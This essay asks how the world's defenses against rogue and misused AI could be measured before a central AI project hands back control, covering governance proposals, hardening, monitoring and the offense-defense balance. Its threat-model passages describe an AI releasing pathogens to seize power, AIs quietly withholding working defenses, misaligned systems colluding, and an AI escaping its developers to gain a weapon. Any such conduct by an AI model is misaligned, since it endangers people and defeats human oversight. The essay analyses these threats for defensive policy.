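# Can the World's Defenses Against Rogue AI Be Measured Well Enough to Hand Back Control?

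## Why handing back control needs a test of the world's defenses

Some plans for advanced AI would put a single body in charge of the technology while it threatens to cause a global catastrophe, and would have that body give up its powers once the threat had passed. The people who write such plans tend to describe in detail how the body would begin, but they have written much less about how anyone would recognize that its work was finished. One proposed answer is that control can go back to ordinary governments, firms and citizens when they could withstand a dangerous AI system without the body's help.

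Two kinds of danger motivate these plans. A *rogue AI* is an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organization responsible for it. *Misuse* is people's deliberate use of AI to cause serious harm, for instance to develop a biological weapon. Defenders against a rogue AI have no operator to arrest or deter, whereas misuse may involve an AI that works exactly as its user wishes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley), also counts accidents by careless users as misuse. Under the definitions used here, a careless user whose system escapes control has created a rogue AI.

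### The case for a central project

A *central project* is a single national or international body that holds exceptional power over advanced AI. One argument for creating one is that when many firms and states race to build the most capable systems, each has a reason to skimp on safety, and the least careful of them may determine the outcome for everybody. A monopolist could stop for a few months at a dangerous point without being overtaken.

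Security is the other main argument. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) studies a scenario in which the US government takes over the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, which she defines as AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas). She cites a RAND Corporation report that found companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models without government help. She takes no position on whether centralization is wise, but she notes that in 2024 a US commission on relations with China urged a program like the Manhattan Project.

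Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a concrete version, modeled on Intelsat, the organization that governments set up to run communications satellites. Its author calls the research note work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and a proportional share of the votes, and the other eight founders would together hold 15% of the equity. Members would agree not to train any AI model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's approval, and the draft treaty would let the project change that limit. Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States, and leaders of every founding country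 would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt its models and distribute the parts among the founders. Countries that trained large models without permission would lose all AI-related trade.

Several of the proposal's safeguards exist because these powers are so large. The kill switches and divided encryption are there in case the United States tries to seize the project after it has built AGI. Forethought lists the concentration and abuse of power among the disadvantages of an international project compared with regulated private development, but still tentatively favors an international project. MIRI's team is more critical of a purely American project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, it rates the risk of misuse as low, because dangerous systems would spread less, but the risks of war, loss of control and a lasting authoritarian regime as high. *AGI governance through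 multi-sovereign deterrence*, a 2026 proposal for an international body that controls computing power, lets national governments keep their own means of halting dangerous activity, partly to guard against tyranny by the new body.

The longer a central project lasts, the more likely it is to come under the control of people who want to keep its powers for themselves. If the chance of this were 1% each year, it would be about 10% over ten years and about 40% over fifty. The 1% figure is illustrative, and a real risk would be unlikely to stay constant. Still, a risk that might be tolerable in an emergency measure could be too high for a permanent institution.

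Some writers would avoid the problem by never gathering the power in one place. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues for many acts by many people and institutions rather than one decisive act, and accepts that this takes more coordination. In July 2026 Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay by six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who want to stretch the approach to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) over perhaps a decade. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), their plan would spread power widely and keep the whole course reversible. Such plans make handing back control a smaller problem, but somebody still has to decide when to lift the restrictions. The worldwide halt that MIRI's team prefers would last until the field had "justified confidence" that progress could resume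 without catastrophic risk, and that condition would also need a test.

### The acute risk period

The term "acute risk period", for the time that a central project is meant to cover, goes back at least to December 2017, when MIRI (2017) set out its view of the world's strategic situation in a fundraising appeal. MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future, which it argued people can choose well only in a stable period, with time to build up knowledge and judgment. That stable period can begin only after the acute risk period ends, because irreversible decisions made under the threat of imminent catastrophe are likely to be terrible. MIRI thought the acute risk period would most likely be ended by some new technology, which an early AGI would help develop by carrying out a small set of concrete tasks. The AGI would belong to a project with enough of a lead over its rivals to spend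 time on safety.

Some readers took this for MIRI's own plan of action. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explained that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things went well. The discussion below that post added some detail about MIRI's view of a trustworthy project. Its whole chain of command would understand how dangerous the work was, and its non-technical leaders would be unable to interfere if the technical leaders needed to abort. It would also have the humility not to rush ahead with every idea that sounded good. These are qualities of the people who run the project, and neither text contains a test that they or anyone else could use to tell whether the acute risk period was over.

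Later writers took up the phrase and disagreed about what follows the emergency. The essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* accepts that a small group may have to stabilize the world, and argues that the group must then hand the large decisions back to some healthy process. It is fairly optimistic that this would happen. It argues that anyone competent and sane enough to end the acute risk period would probably also see why they should not keep the power, and that serious researchers in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) already think this way. That may be true of the researchers, but it is less reassuring about a project of the kind Forethought describes, which would answer to governments.

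Casper is more pessimistic in *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI* (transformative AI). He argues that the acute period ends only when whoever controls the technology forms a regime that keeps dangerous actors out, means well, lasts, and succeeds at alignment. He also requires the ability to survive disasters. He doubts that good intentions would hold, because control over much of the world gives insiders a strong incentive to seize power. His solution also differs from a handover, because a regime that meets his conditions could end the acute period and still keep exclusive control forever.

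Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "acute risk period", which has at least two meanings. In the narrow sense, close to MIRI's, it is the time when the first builders of AGI, or others close behind them, might destroy the world with it. A central project using this meaning might disband once the first builders had behaved well, even while people elsewhere were learning to design pathogens with AI. The phrase is also used more broadly for any time in which people can destroy civilization by any means, including nuclear war. That period began with the nuclear arsenals and ends only when humanity has spread too far for any single act to destroy it. This may take centuries, so a project that waited for the end would be effectively permanent. A commenter under Casper's essay made the related point that AI may be only one of several technologies that make irreversible destruction easier,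 in which case solving the AI problem would only delay the danger until the next one arrives.

A definition between these extremes suits the decision better. Under it, the *acute risk period* is the time during which one AI system, or one actor using AI, could cause an irreversible global catastrophe. This covers both rogue AI and misuse, whether the AI comes from the first builders or later ones. It excludes a nuclear war in which AI plays no part, because a body with power over AI would have no special claim to manage that risk.

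### Defensive stability as the trigger

*Defensive stability* is a state in which attacks by rogue or misused AI are very unlikely to cause irreversible catastrophe, even without the central project's exceptional powers. The last clause makes the condition demanding. A world may be quiet because its hospitals, power grids and laboratories can look after themselves, or because the project is holding every dangerous actor down. Only the former is defensive stability, and a record of calm years does not distinguish between them. Casper's exclusive regime could be perfectly calm and still fail. (Writers disagree about what a stable world would look like in detail.)

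The idea ties the sharing of power to the strength of defenses. The same link appears in the debate over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, argues that such models help prevent the concentration of power but require robust defenses against misuse. A central project that gave up its monopoly would face the same tradeoff on a much larger scale.

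A fixed date is one of two simpler alternatives to such a test. Forethought's draft treaty describes its own terms as interim and calls for definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. Everyone can understand a date, and a leadership that wants to stay on can't easily reinterpret it. But if AGI arrived in 2030, the deadline would fall in 2035 regardless of the state of the world's defenses. The clause also calls for new arrangements, which could include another term for the monopoly. And the date still depends on judgment, since the draft leaves it to an expert committee, if necessary, to decide when AGI has arrived.

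The other trigger is a finding that the project's own AI is aligned. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a centralized project to keep clear metrics on this from the start, such as how far its developers can reduce deception or reward hacking (when an AI exploits flaws in how its developers score it) as models grow. Forethought's treaty likewise defines "safe" by the properties of the models the project builds. Such findings matter for defense, because a government would be foolish to guard its networks with an AI it could not trust, but they don't cover systems the project did not build. A reply under Casper's essay gives the example of a terrorist whose powerful AI is well aligned with the terrorist's goals. After a handover, more people would be free to build their own AI, and a certificate for the project's model would be little evidence about theirs.

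### Two ways of being wrong

Whoever decides that defensive stability has arrived, or has not, can make two mistakes.

The project may hand back control too early. Restrictions would then lapse, more actors would build or obtain dangerous systems, and one of those systems or actors could do irreversible harm. That harm would affect everyone alive, including people in countries that had no vote in the project, and the generations that would have followed. A government that noticed the mistake in time might try to take the powers back, but by then other organizations might have taken over the project's staff and data centers, and copies of its models might be circulating.

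The project may also keep control after the danger has passed. If it did, under Forethought's scheme, companies outside the project would still need permission to train large models, countries out of favor would remain shut out of AI-related trade, and most of the world's population would live under decisions made mainly by nine governments. The people who run the project would be least burdened by this, and some would gain from it. They would therefore have a motive to overestimate the remaining danger, while excluded companies and countries would have a motive to underestimate it. The United States, with 52% of the equity, could also block any amendment to the treaty, because amendments need two-thirds of the votes.

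Holding on to control for too long sacrifices some freedom and growth, and the mistake can be corrected only while the project remains willing and able to let go. If the project hardens into a permanent regime, the harm is irreversible, and MIRI's team lists authoritarian lock-in alongside loss of control as a core risk. The world might also never pass the test. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the team doubts that defense can keep up in biology, where weapons look much easier to make than to stop. If that is right, waiting for defensive stability amounts to never handing back control, and supporters of waiting should say so at the outset. How much evidence a handover should require depends on how likely and how harmful it would be to hand back control too early or too late, so the decision calls for a numerical rule.

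### Condition and indicator

Nobody can observe defensive stability directly, because it concerns attacks that have not happened, in a world from which the project has already withdrawn. People can instead observe *indicators*, which are quantities that serve as evidence about it.

Before removing the cast from a broken leg, a doctor needs to know whether the bone will carry the patient's weight without it. She cannot see that directly, so she looks for new bone on an X-ray, asks whether it hurts when she presses, and counts the weeks since the fracture. Any of these signs can mislead her. The patient's ability to stand comfortably in the cast is almost no evidence that the bone is ready, because the cast is taking the load. Similarly, ten years without a catastrophe under a central project would be weak evidence that the world could defend itself without the project, because the project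 would have been protecting it.

The project has less evidence for its indicators than doctors have for X-rays. Doctors know how far to trust an X-ray because they have removed many casts and seen which legs held. No central project has yet handed back control of advanced AI, so no one has a record of which indicators went with a safe handover and which with a disastrous one. People therefore have to argue for the link between indicator and condition case by case. For example, if suppliers of synthetic DNA check a growing share of their orders for dangerous sequences, a would-be attacker may have fewer places to buy, or the suppliers who do not check may have dropped out of the count.

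## What would count as a world that can withstand rogue AI

Anyone who claims that an indicator tracks defensive stability first has to say what a defended world would be like, and writers describe quite different worlds. In some, indoor air is clean and nobody can break into software. In others, governments notice every dangerous project, or trustworthy AI systems far outnumber the rest. Some writers doubt that any of this would stop a superintelligence, and others doubt that the world needs a central project. Each account implies different measurements, so a project that does well on its chosen measure could do badly on all the others.

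### Hardening

Hardening means making the targets of an attack difficult to damage, whoever the attacker is. Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, builds a program on this idea in *d/acc*. He wants engineers to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and to prefer those that don't give more power to a central authority. He applies this to physical security, biology, computer networks and public information. His reason is partly political. He argues that decentralized and democratic societies do well when defense is easy, and that when it is hard, the likely result is either war until the strongest party rules or a self-appointed protector who never leaves. If he is right, a central project that handed back control while attackers still had the advantage would not restore the old distribution of power for long.

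In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applies the program to a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI that controls most of the world releases a dozen quietly spreading pathogens in major cities in 2030, waits until almost everyone is infected, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin replies that technologies already under development could make such a clean victory much less likely. He guesses that better air would cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, that people staying home as soon as they learned they were infected, with immediate detection, would cut it by another factor of 3, and that modestly strengthening the airways' immune defenses would cut it by a further factor of 1.5. He puts the combined reduction at a factor of perhaps 10 to 20, which he thinks would be enough to stop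 every existing airborne disease, including measles.

For measles, this works only near the top of his range. Epidemiologists usually estimate that one case infects 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so a tenfold cut would still leave each case infecting more than one person. The total also depends on how widely the equipment is installed. If clean air covered only half of the places where people catch diseases, its factor would fall from 4 to 1.6, and the total from 18 to about 7. Buterin accepts that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timeline today, but he argues that if AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, another AI can install lamps and filters in buildings by then. For a handover, though, only the lamps and filters already installed would count.

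The defenses don't have to be perfect to be useful. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, and Buterin thinks a high chance of even partial failure could deter it from attacking. (This would be less of a deterrent to an AI that expected its developers to replace it next month.)

He also sets three preconditions for saving more than a small community of hobbyists. Local authorities have to run physical security, and they can't all be puppets of the leading AI. That AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once. And it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves. A project that adopted this account would need to count more than filters and software flaws. For instance, it would also need to count how many cities' police forces depend on the same supplier, since an attacker who got into that supplier's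 systems might get into all of them.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, shared the essay and argued with it. Another reader objected that in the scenario AI systems would be developing all the defensive technology, and the best of those systems are allied with one another. They could fail to invent a defense that would prevent a takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Kokotajlo thinks they could do this without arousing suspicion. An AI could make a show of funding every kind of defensive project except the ones that would work, and people would never agree that the gaps were evidence of bad intent. He compares this with OpenAI. In his view, if its leaders cared a lot about limiting the company's power, it would be developing better ways to do so, but hardly anyone treats the omission as damning because there is no consensus that the company should be doing this.

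Tom Davidson, another participant, proposed that the developers ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive ideas and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts came up with an excellent idea that the AI hadn't listed, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the developers could train it not to. Davidson doubted that a company would go to this much trouble and was unsure how much the comparison would help.

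The objection is especially hard for a central project to answer. Buterin relies on the world's second-strongest AI to build defenses that the strongest one would prefer nobody had, but a successful monopoly has no such rival. The same family of models might design the defenses, install them and report on how well they work. A monopoly could still run Davidson's comparison if the experts were independent of the project.

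### Monitoring and prevention

Buterin wants more defenses that protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") and fewer that hunt down attackers. Kokotajlo agrees that protection is preferable where it is available, but he points out that societies deal with murder by hunting murderers, because they can't feasibly protect everyone from every possible attack. On Kokotajlo's account, the world is safe when somebody reliably catches dangerous projects in time.

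The argument starts from the "deployment problem". A developer close to building very powerful AI may cause a disaster by rushing, but if it waits, someone less careful may get there first. The hope is that careful developers and governments will together have enough power at any time to contain the careless ones, either by stopping them from launching a dangerous system or by limiting the damage afterwards. Monitoring would begin with tests for dangerous AI and companies' promises to act on the results, which governments would later turn into regulation. Eventually states might watch foreign AI projects as the United States watches for signs of nuclear weapons programs. Even partial monitoring could delay dangerous systems.

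Bostrom makes the general case for prevention in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom calls this last group the "apocalyptic residual". He writes that it is plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it and cannot be deterred, which would be more than 8,000 people today. If each of them could destroy a city, civilization would not last. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis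 is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He also distinguishes between closing a vulnerability and stabilizing the world. A vulnerability *closes* when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep the damage acceptable, or when the dangerous act becomes infeasible again. The world is *stabilized* when policing or global governance prevents an open vulnerability from leading to catastrophe. A project could safely leave once the vulnerabilities had closed, but if the world were only stabilized, somebody else would have to keep it stable after the project left.

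A permanent monitor creates a difficulty for this account because it keeps part of the power that the project promised to give up. In Bostrom's most intensive example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings, and officers can send a police unit or a drone. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. A central project that kept only a system like this could still watch and arrest anyone on Earth. Buterin objects that the center is often itself the source of risk. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he also warns that a powerful AI could subvert top-down defenses and use them to attack.

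Some forms of central control are less intrusive. Kokotajlo wants international coordination on AI development that would be a hegemon only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Another reader replied that each of the Council's five permanent members has a veto, so a binding treaty is a long way off. Buterin would accept a standing emergency brake if he became convinced that liability rules were not enough. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The bodies could withhold them to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Nobody could use the brake to favor one country, because the signatures would work for all the chips or for none. Even an opponent of central control might therefore leave a central power in place, so a certificate of defensive stability has to list any power that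 remains and who holds it. If defense depends on monitoring, the natural indicators are the share of dangerous projects that monitors can see and how often they intervene in time.

### Outnumbering dangerous systems

A third group of arguments assumes that some AI systems will be unaligned, and relies on keeping them in a small minority. They depend on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a strategy that would gain them about as much. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player cannot have a winning strategy in a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make an arbitrary opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

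Applied to AI, the assumption suggests that people with 99% of the world's resources and aligned AI to help them could expect to end up with about 99% of the influence. They might do even better by joining forces to shut down the unaligned systems. A central project could therefore measure the share of computing power and wealth controlled by people whose AI is aligned.

The assumption can fail in many ways, and people who work with it treat it at least partly as a goal to achieve. Alignment has to succeed first, because otherwise unaligned systems may be good at things that people can't get their own AI to do. An unaligned AI can threaten to kill people, and its opponents can't copy that strategy if they care about the victims. An aligned AI that defers to its users may also repeat their mistakes, or hold back from plans they can't understand. Some people will hand their resources to an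 unaligned system because they wrongly think it is a good idea. A defensive AI also has to obey laws that an attacker can ignore.

A deeper problem with using the assumption to justify a handover is that the assumption concerns shares of influence, while defensive stability concerns destruction. A faction with 1% of the world's resources might have little say in the distant future and still be able to release a pathogen. Whether 99% is a safe majority depends on the *offense-defense balance*, the resources an attacker needs to succeed compared with those a defender needs to stop the attack.

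Counting AI systems could also mislead. In the discussion of Buterin's reply, Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences with no aligned one among them would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Someone else suggested that one of them might betray the others if people offered it a larger share, but Thane Ruthenis answered that people could not enforce such a deal. Even hundreds of AI companies might not produce very independent systems, since they would train them with similar methods on similar data. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader during the period of fastest progress. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects aligning it to set that company back by more than three months. Davidson was less worried about such gaps. He argued that an AI takeover and the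 physical defenses against it would both take years, so a six-month delay seemed tolerable.

### Doubts that any defense would hold

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, think that hardening the world is close to hopeless as protection against a superintelligence. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they consider the two defenses people mention most, controls on DNA synthesis and better computer security. Even if American regulators stopped American laboratories from synthesizing dangerous DNA, a laboratory elsewhere might still do it for a high enough price, and an AI might design a sequence that no list of known viruses would catch. In computer security, simple AI systems could patch many superficial flaws, but there are deeper ones. They argue that an AI capable of rebuilding the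 internet so thoroughly that a superintelligence could find no gap would almost surely be dangerous itself.

They argue more generally that any channel a superintelligence can use for good can also be used for harm. Even if the DNA suppliers and the internet were locked down, it could found a religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory. Most likely, they think, it would find a route that nobody can anticipate today. They conclude that the realistic time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before anyone creates it. If they are right, figures about filters and patches could never justify a handover, and the only indicator that mattered would be whether anyone could still build a superintelligence.

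The argument that a superintelligence might find an unforeseen route is hard to answer, because evidence about known routes doesn't bear on it. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to how much any particular defense is worth. Buterin replies that if a hundred million superintelligent copies, thinking thousands of times faster than people, can't produce code without serious flaws, then superintelligence is less powerful than *AI 2027* assumes. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that only the attacker has superintelligence, but it requires some of the copies to be working for the defenders. The doubt about unforeseen routes also doesn't extend to weaker attackers. Screening DNA orders could stop a terrorist with an ordinary open-weight model even if a superintelligence would find another supplier. A claim about the world's defenses therefore has to specify how capable the attacker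 is.

Casper bases his doubts on institutions. He lists five requirements, from excluding dangerous actors to surviving disasters, and says only that the risk rises with each one that fails. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The 80% is invented, but the calculation shows why a long list of requirements is discouraging even when every item looks likely. To show how hard exclusion is, Casper points to 2022, when OpenAI, Google, Midjourney, Meta and another company all released similar image generators between April and November. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares about what happens after a failure. He thinks the world is big and able to fight back, so there might be a decent amount of time between the creation of a dangerous AI and extinction, and governments that could detect and respond quickly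 might use it.

### Resilience without a central project

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share Buterin's interest in defense but see no need for a body that would take control and later have to hand it back. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, whose effects spread through society over decades. They put the main defenses against misuse and misaligned AI outside the model, at the point where an attack would do damage. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, but mail filters and browsers can block the fraud whoever wrote it. They call their overall strategy resilience. It means making a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, less likely to lead to harm, and limiting the harm that does occur.

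They think nonproliferation, a policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands, would make the world more fragile. The necessary knowledge is already widespread, and enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian as the cost of training falls. If everyone relied on a handful of models, one flaw could affect all of them at once, as happened in the 2000s when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. A central project that waits for the world's defenses to improve might therefore weaken them. They recommend measuring the offense-defense balance in each domain, rather than only what AI could do for attackers.

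Their case depends on AI spreading slowly. They acknowledge that some measures they favor, including open model releases, might make a superintelligence harder to control if one arrived, and they want governments to be ready to change course. They also leave out military AI, though Buterin considers actors close to the military the main source of danger. If AI spread faster than they expect, a world that had followed their advice might have good mail filters but no way to stop a dangerous training run. Still, their criticism gives a central project a reason to check whether its restrictions are holding back defenders.

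### A statement that someone could test

These accounts differ partly because they concern different attackers and different harms. The world might be able to withstand a lone criminal using last year's model but not a superintelligence. A claim that the world can withstand rogue AI would have to specify at least the following before people could check it.

| Field | What it must settle | Illustrative entry |
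|---|---|---|
| Threats | Which dangers the statement covers | Rogue AI and misuse of AI |
| Attackers | Who they are, and what AI and resources they have | Rogue AIs, private groups and states, with the best AI that each could build or obtain after the handover |
| Harm | What counts as a catastrophe | The death of 15% of the world's population, or permanent loss of control to an AI or a small group |
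| Probability | The highest acceptable risk | 0.1% a year |
| Period | How long the claim holds | Ten years from the handover |
| Powers removed | What the project gives up | Licenses for large training runs, trade sanctions and kill switches |
| Powers kept | What remains, and who holds it | National laws on DNA screening |

The first part of the entry for harm comes from Bostrom, who counts civilization as devastated if something happens that is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because lesser disasters would already justify drastic measures. The example adds permanent loss of control because a threshold based only on deaths would exclude a takeover that killed few people at first.

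The entry for attackers may be the hardest to write, because it has to cover those the handover would create as well as the groups that existed under the project's restrictions. Leaving out states would make the test much easier to pass, but it would exclude the actors that worry Buterin most. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the world could never withstand a superintelligence, so a project would have to limit its claim to less capable attackers and say what happens when someone exceeds that limit.

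The probability also needs a stated period. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over ten years and 9.5% over a century. Someone who thinks a 1% chance of losing civilization is far too high would want a limit stricter than 0.1% a year.

The yearly risk is roughly a sum over *domains*, which are the areas, such as biology or computer networks, through which an attack could cause the harm:

yearly risk ≈ sum over all domains of (attempts per year × chance that one attempt succeeds)

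Suppose that people expect one serious biological attempt every two years, with a 0.1% chance that it causes a catastrophe. That contributes 0.05% a year. They also expect 200 attempts a year through computer networks, each with a one-in-a-million chance, which adds 0.02%, and two attempts a year by a rogue AI to take control of governments, each with a 0.01% chance, for another 0.02%. The total is 0.09%, and the world passes. If the chance for biology were 0.2%, the total would be 0.14% and the world would fail, though nothing else had changed. (All of these numbers are invented.)

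The formula is reliable only while the total is small. With 8,000 attackers who each had a 1% chance of success, it would give 80 catastrophes a year, and halving the number of attackers would still leave catastrophe almost certain. Bostrom similarly estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10%. The number of attempts can also depend on the chance of success. A patient rogue AI might wait until it was almost sure to win, so the number of attempts would stay at zero until it attacked. An attack that combined domains, such as hacking outbreak-detection systems and then releasing a pathogen, would need its own entry in the sum.

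Narayanan and Kapoor would reject estimating such probabilities at all. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents because they have records of similar accidents, and poker players can calculate odds because they know the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have neither records nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgment and often differ by orders of magnitude. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay also separates two kinds of uncertainty that a single number can hide. When astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, the outcome was already determined, and further measurement settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war mostly reflects events that have not been decided yet. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment with the asteroid because research might show that the risk is zero.

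The criticism is a good reason to distrust a single total stated with confidence, but a project that refused to write down any number would still be accepting some risk, whether or not it handed back control. With the formula, people can at least separate what they can measure, such as how often a screening system misses a dangerous order, from what they have to guess, and report the guesses as ranges.

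### Whether one undefended domain is enough

The total risk is a sum, so it is at least as large as its largest term. If a world has excellent computer security but no defense against engineered pathogens, its overall safety depends mostly on the risk from pathogens, and averaging its scores in the two domains would hide this. Some writers make the stronger claim that the entire defense fails if attackers can win in any single domain sufficient for takeover. On this view, layers of protection meant to cover each other's gaps don't help when an attacker can go around all of them.

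As stated, the claim is almost true by definition, because it covers only victories "sufficient" for an irreversible global catastrophe. Few victories in one domain would be. An attacker who shut down a country's power grid would have won in that domain and might cause terrible suffering, but engineers could repair the grid and other countries could send help. Releasing a pathogen seems more likely to be sufficient, but the attacker would usually have to obtain materials, find a laboratory and avoid notice, which exposes the plan to defenses outside biology.

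An AI could, for example, try to take over by escaping from its developers, persuading someone to copy it onto a computer that controls a weapon of mass destruction, firing the weapon, and threatening to do it again unless people obey. Defenders could interrupt any of these four steps. If each step succeeded half the time, independently of the others, the whole plan would work about 6% of the time. But if the same skill at deceiving people got the AI through every step, the later defenses would add very little.

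So the argument is right that good scores elsewhere can't compensate for a domain in which attacks are both likely and catastrophic. But it goes too far in treating every weak spot as a route to defeat, because a defense can be partial, and a weak spot matters only in proportion to what an attacker could do with it. Yudkowsky and Soares also worry about routes that nobody has thought of. A project could add an entry for unknown domains to the sum, but it would have to estimate that entry mostly by judgment.

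### Why a quiet record proves little

One could also count the years without a catastrophe instead of assessing each domain. If the annual risk, r, is constant and the years are independent, the chance of n years in a row without a catastrophe is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which a run that long would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

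After 30 quiet years the bound is about 10% a year, and after 100 years it is about 3%. The rule is a little too high for very short records. After ten years it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%. Showing that the risk was below the 0.1% in the example would take about 3,000 quiet years, nearly three times the lifespan of the Republic of Venice, which Casper gives as the longest-lived continuous government in history. A bound of 26% after ten quiet years doesn't mean that the risk is 26%. Someone might have excellent reasons to think it far lower, but those reasons would have to come from something other than the quiet years.

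Real conditions are worse than the calculation assumes. The risk would change from year to year as AI improved, so a quiet decade with weak systems would be little evidence about the next decade with stronger ones. Years under the project's protection don't count at all. A project could gather some relevant experience by withdrawing its powers in stages, but it would not realistically wait three thousand years between stages. The record is also a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because only survivors can consult it, and they will find no extinction in it however great the danger was.

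The same rule is more useful for the parts of the sum than for the whole. Nobody can run 3,000 trial years, but a government could send DNA manufacturers 3,000 disguised orders for dangerous DNA. If the companies caught every one, the 95% upper bound on the chance of missing such an order would be about 0.1%. That bound would apply only to disguises the testers had thought of, and an attacker with a better AI might think of others.

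## The offense-defense balance and why it is hard to measure

Every term in the sum of yearly risks includes the chance that one attempt succeeds, and that chance depends on the offense-defense balance. Scholars of international relations have argued since the late 1970s about how to define the balance and whether anyone can measure it. If a project could look up the balance for computer networks or biology, it would have much of the information it needs for a handover.

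### A ratio of costs

Robert Jervis developed the idea of an offense-defense balance in 1978 in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma", an article about how states that only want to be safe can end up threatening one another. When one state arms itself, its neighbors may feel less secure and arm in turn. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, summarizes Jervis as arguing that this competition tends to be fiercer when technology, geography and politics make attacks cheaper and more effective. Jervis distinguished the effectiveness of money spent on attack and defense from the advantage of striking first, but most later writers have kept only the measure based on spending.

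Twenty years later, Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, answered critics who said that the theory had no agreed definition of the balance and that nobody could measure it. They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a country has deployed forces worth $10 billion and an invader would need forces worth $30 billion to take its territory, the balance is 3. A higher number is better for the defender.

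The same arithmetic works for other kinds of attack. Suppose a hospital chain spends $1 million a year protecting its network, and an attacker would have to spend $3 million to shut it down. The balance is again 3. If new AI tools cut the attacker's cost to $500,000, the balance falls to 0.5.

With a balance of 3, the hospitals could keep out a gang with $100,000, but a government willing to spend $50 million could still get in. Estimating the risk to the hospitals requires knowing who might attack and how much money they have, as well as the ratio.

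The ratio may also change with the amount the hospitals spend. Sean Lynn-Jones's earlier definition treats it as fixed, so if $3 million of attack is just enough to defeat $1 million of defense, $6 million must be just enough to defeat $2 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this assumption by tying the ratio to what the defender has deployed. Both definitions still assume that an attacker who spends enough is certain to succeed. Garfinkel and Dafoe replace the ratio with a function that gives the expected success of an attack for any pair of investments. One can then ask how likely an attacker is to win with the same resources as the defender, which is closer to the probability that a certificate needs.

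### What the costs leave out

Governments have misjudged the balance before, even for weapons they owned and could test. European governments failed to foresee the long war of attrition that began in 1914. As Garfinkel and Dafoe note, a common explanation is that these governments hadn't recognized how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance toward defense. A central project that similarly underestimated defenses against AI would keep its powers too long, while one that overestimated them would give up its powers too early. The project would also be judging systems that change much faster than machine guns did.

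Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, disputes the belief of many analysts and policymakers that attackers have the advantage in computer networks, partly because a comparison of costs ignores what each side gains. She would subtract each side's costs from its benefits and compare the results. For example, a ransomware gang would not spend $5 million to shut down hospitals if it expected to collect $2 million, but someone who simply wanted the hospitals closed might consider $5 million cheap. The people most likely to attempt a catastrophe are probably of the second kind, so high costs would deter them less.

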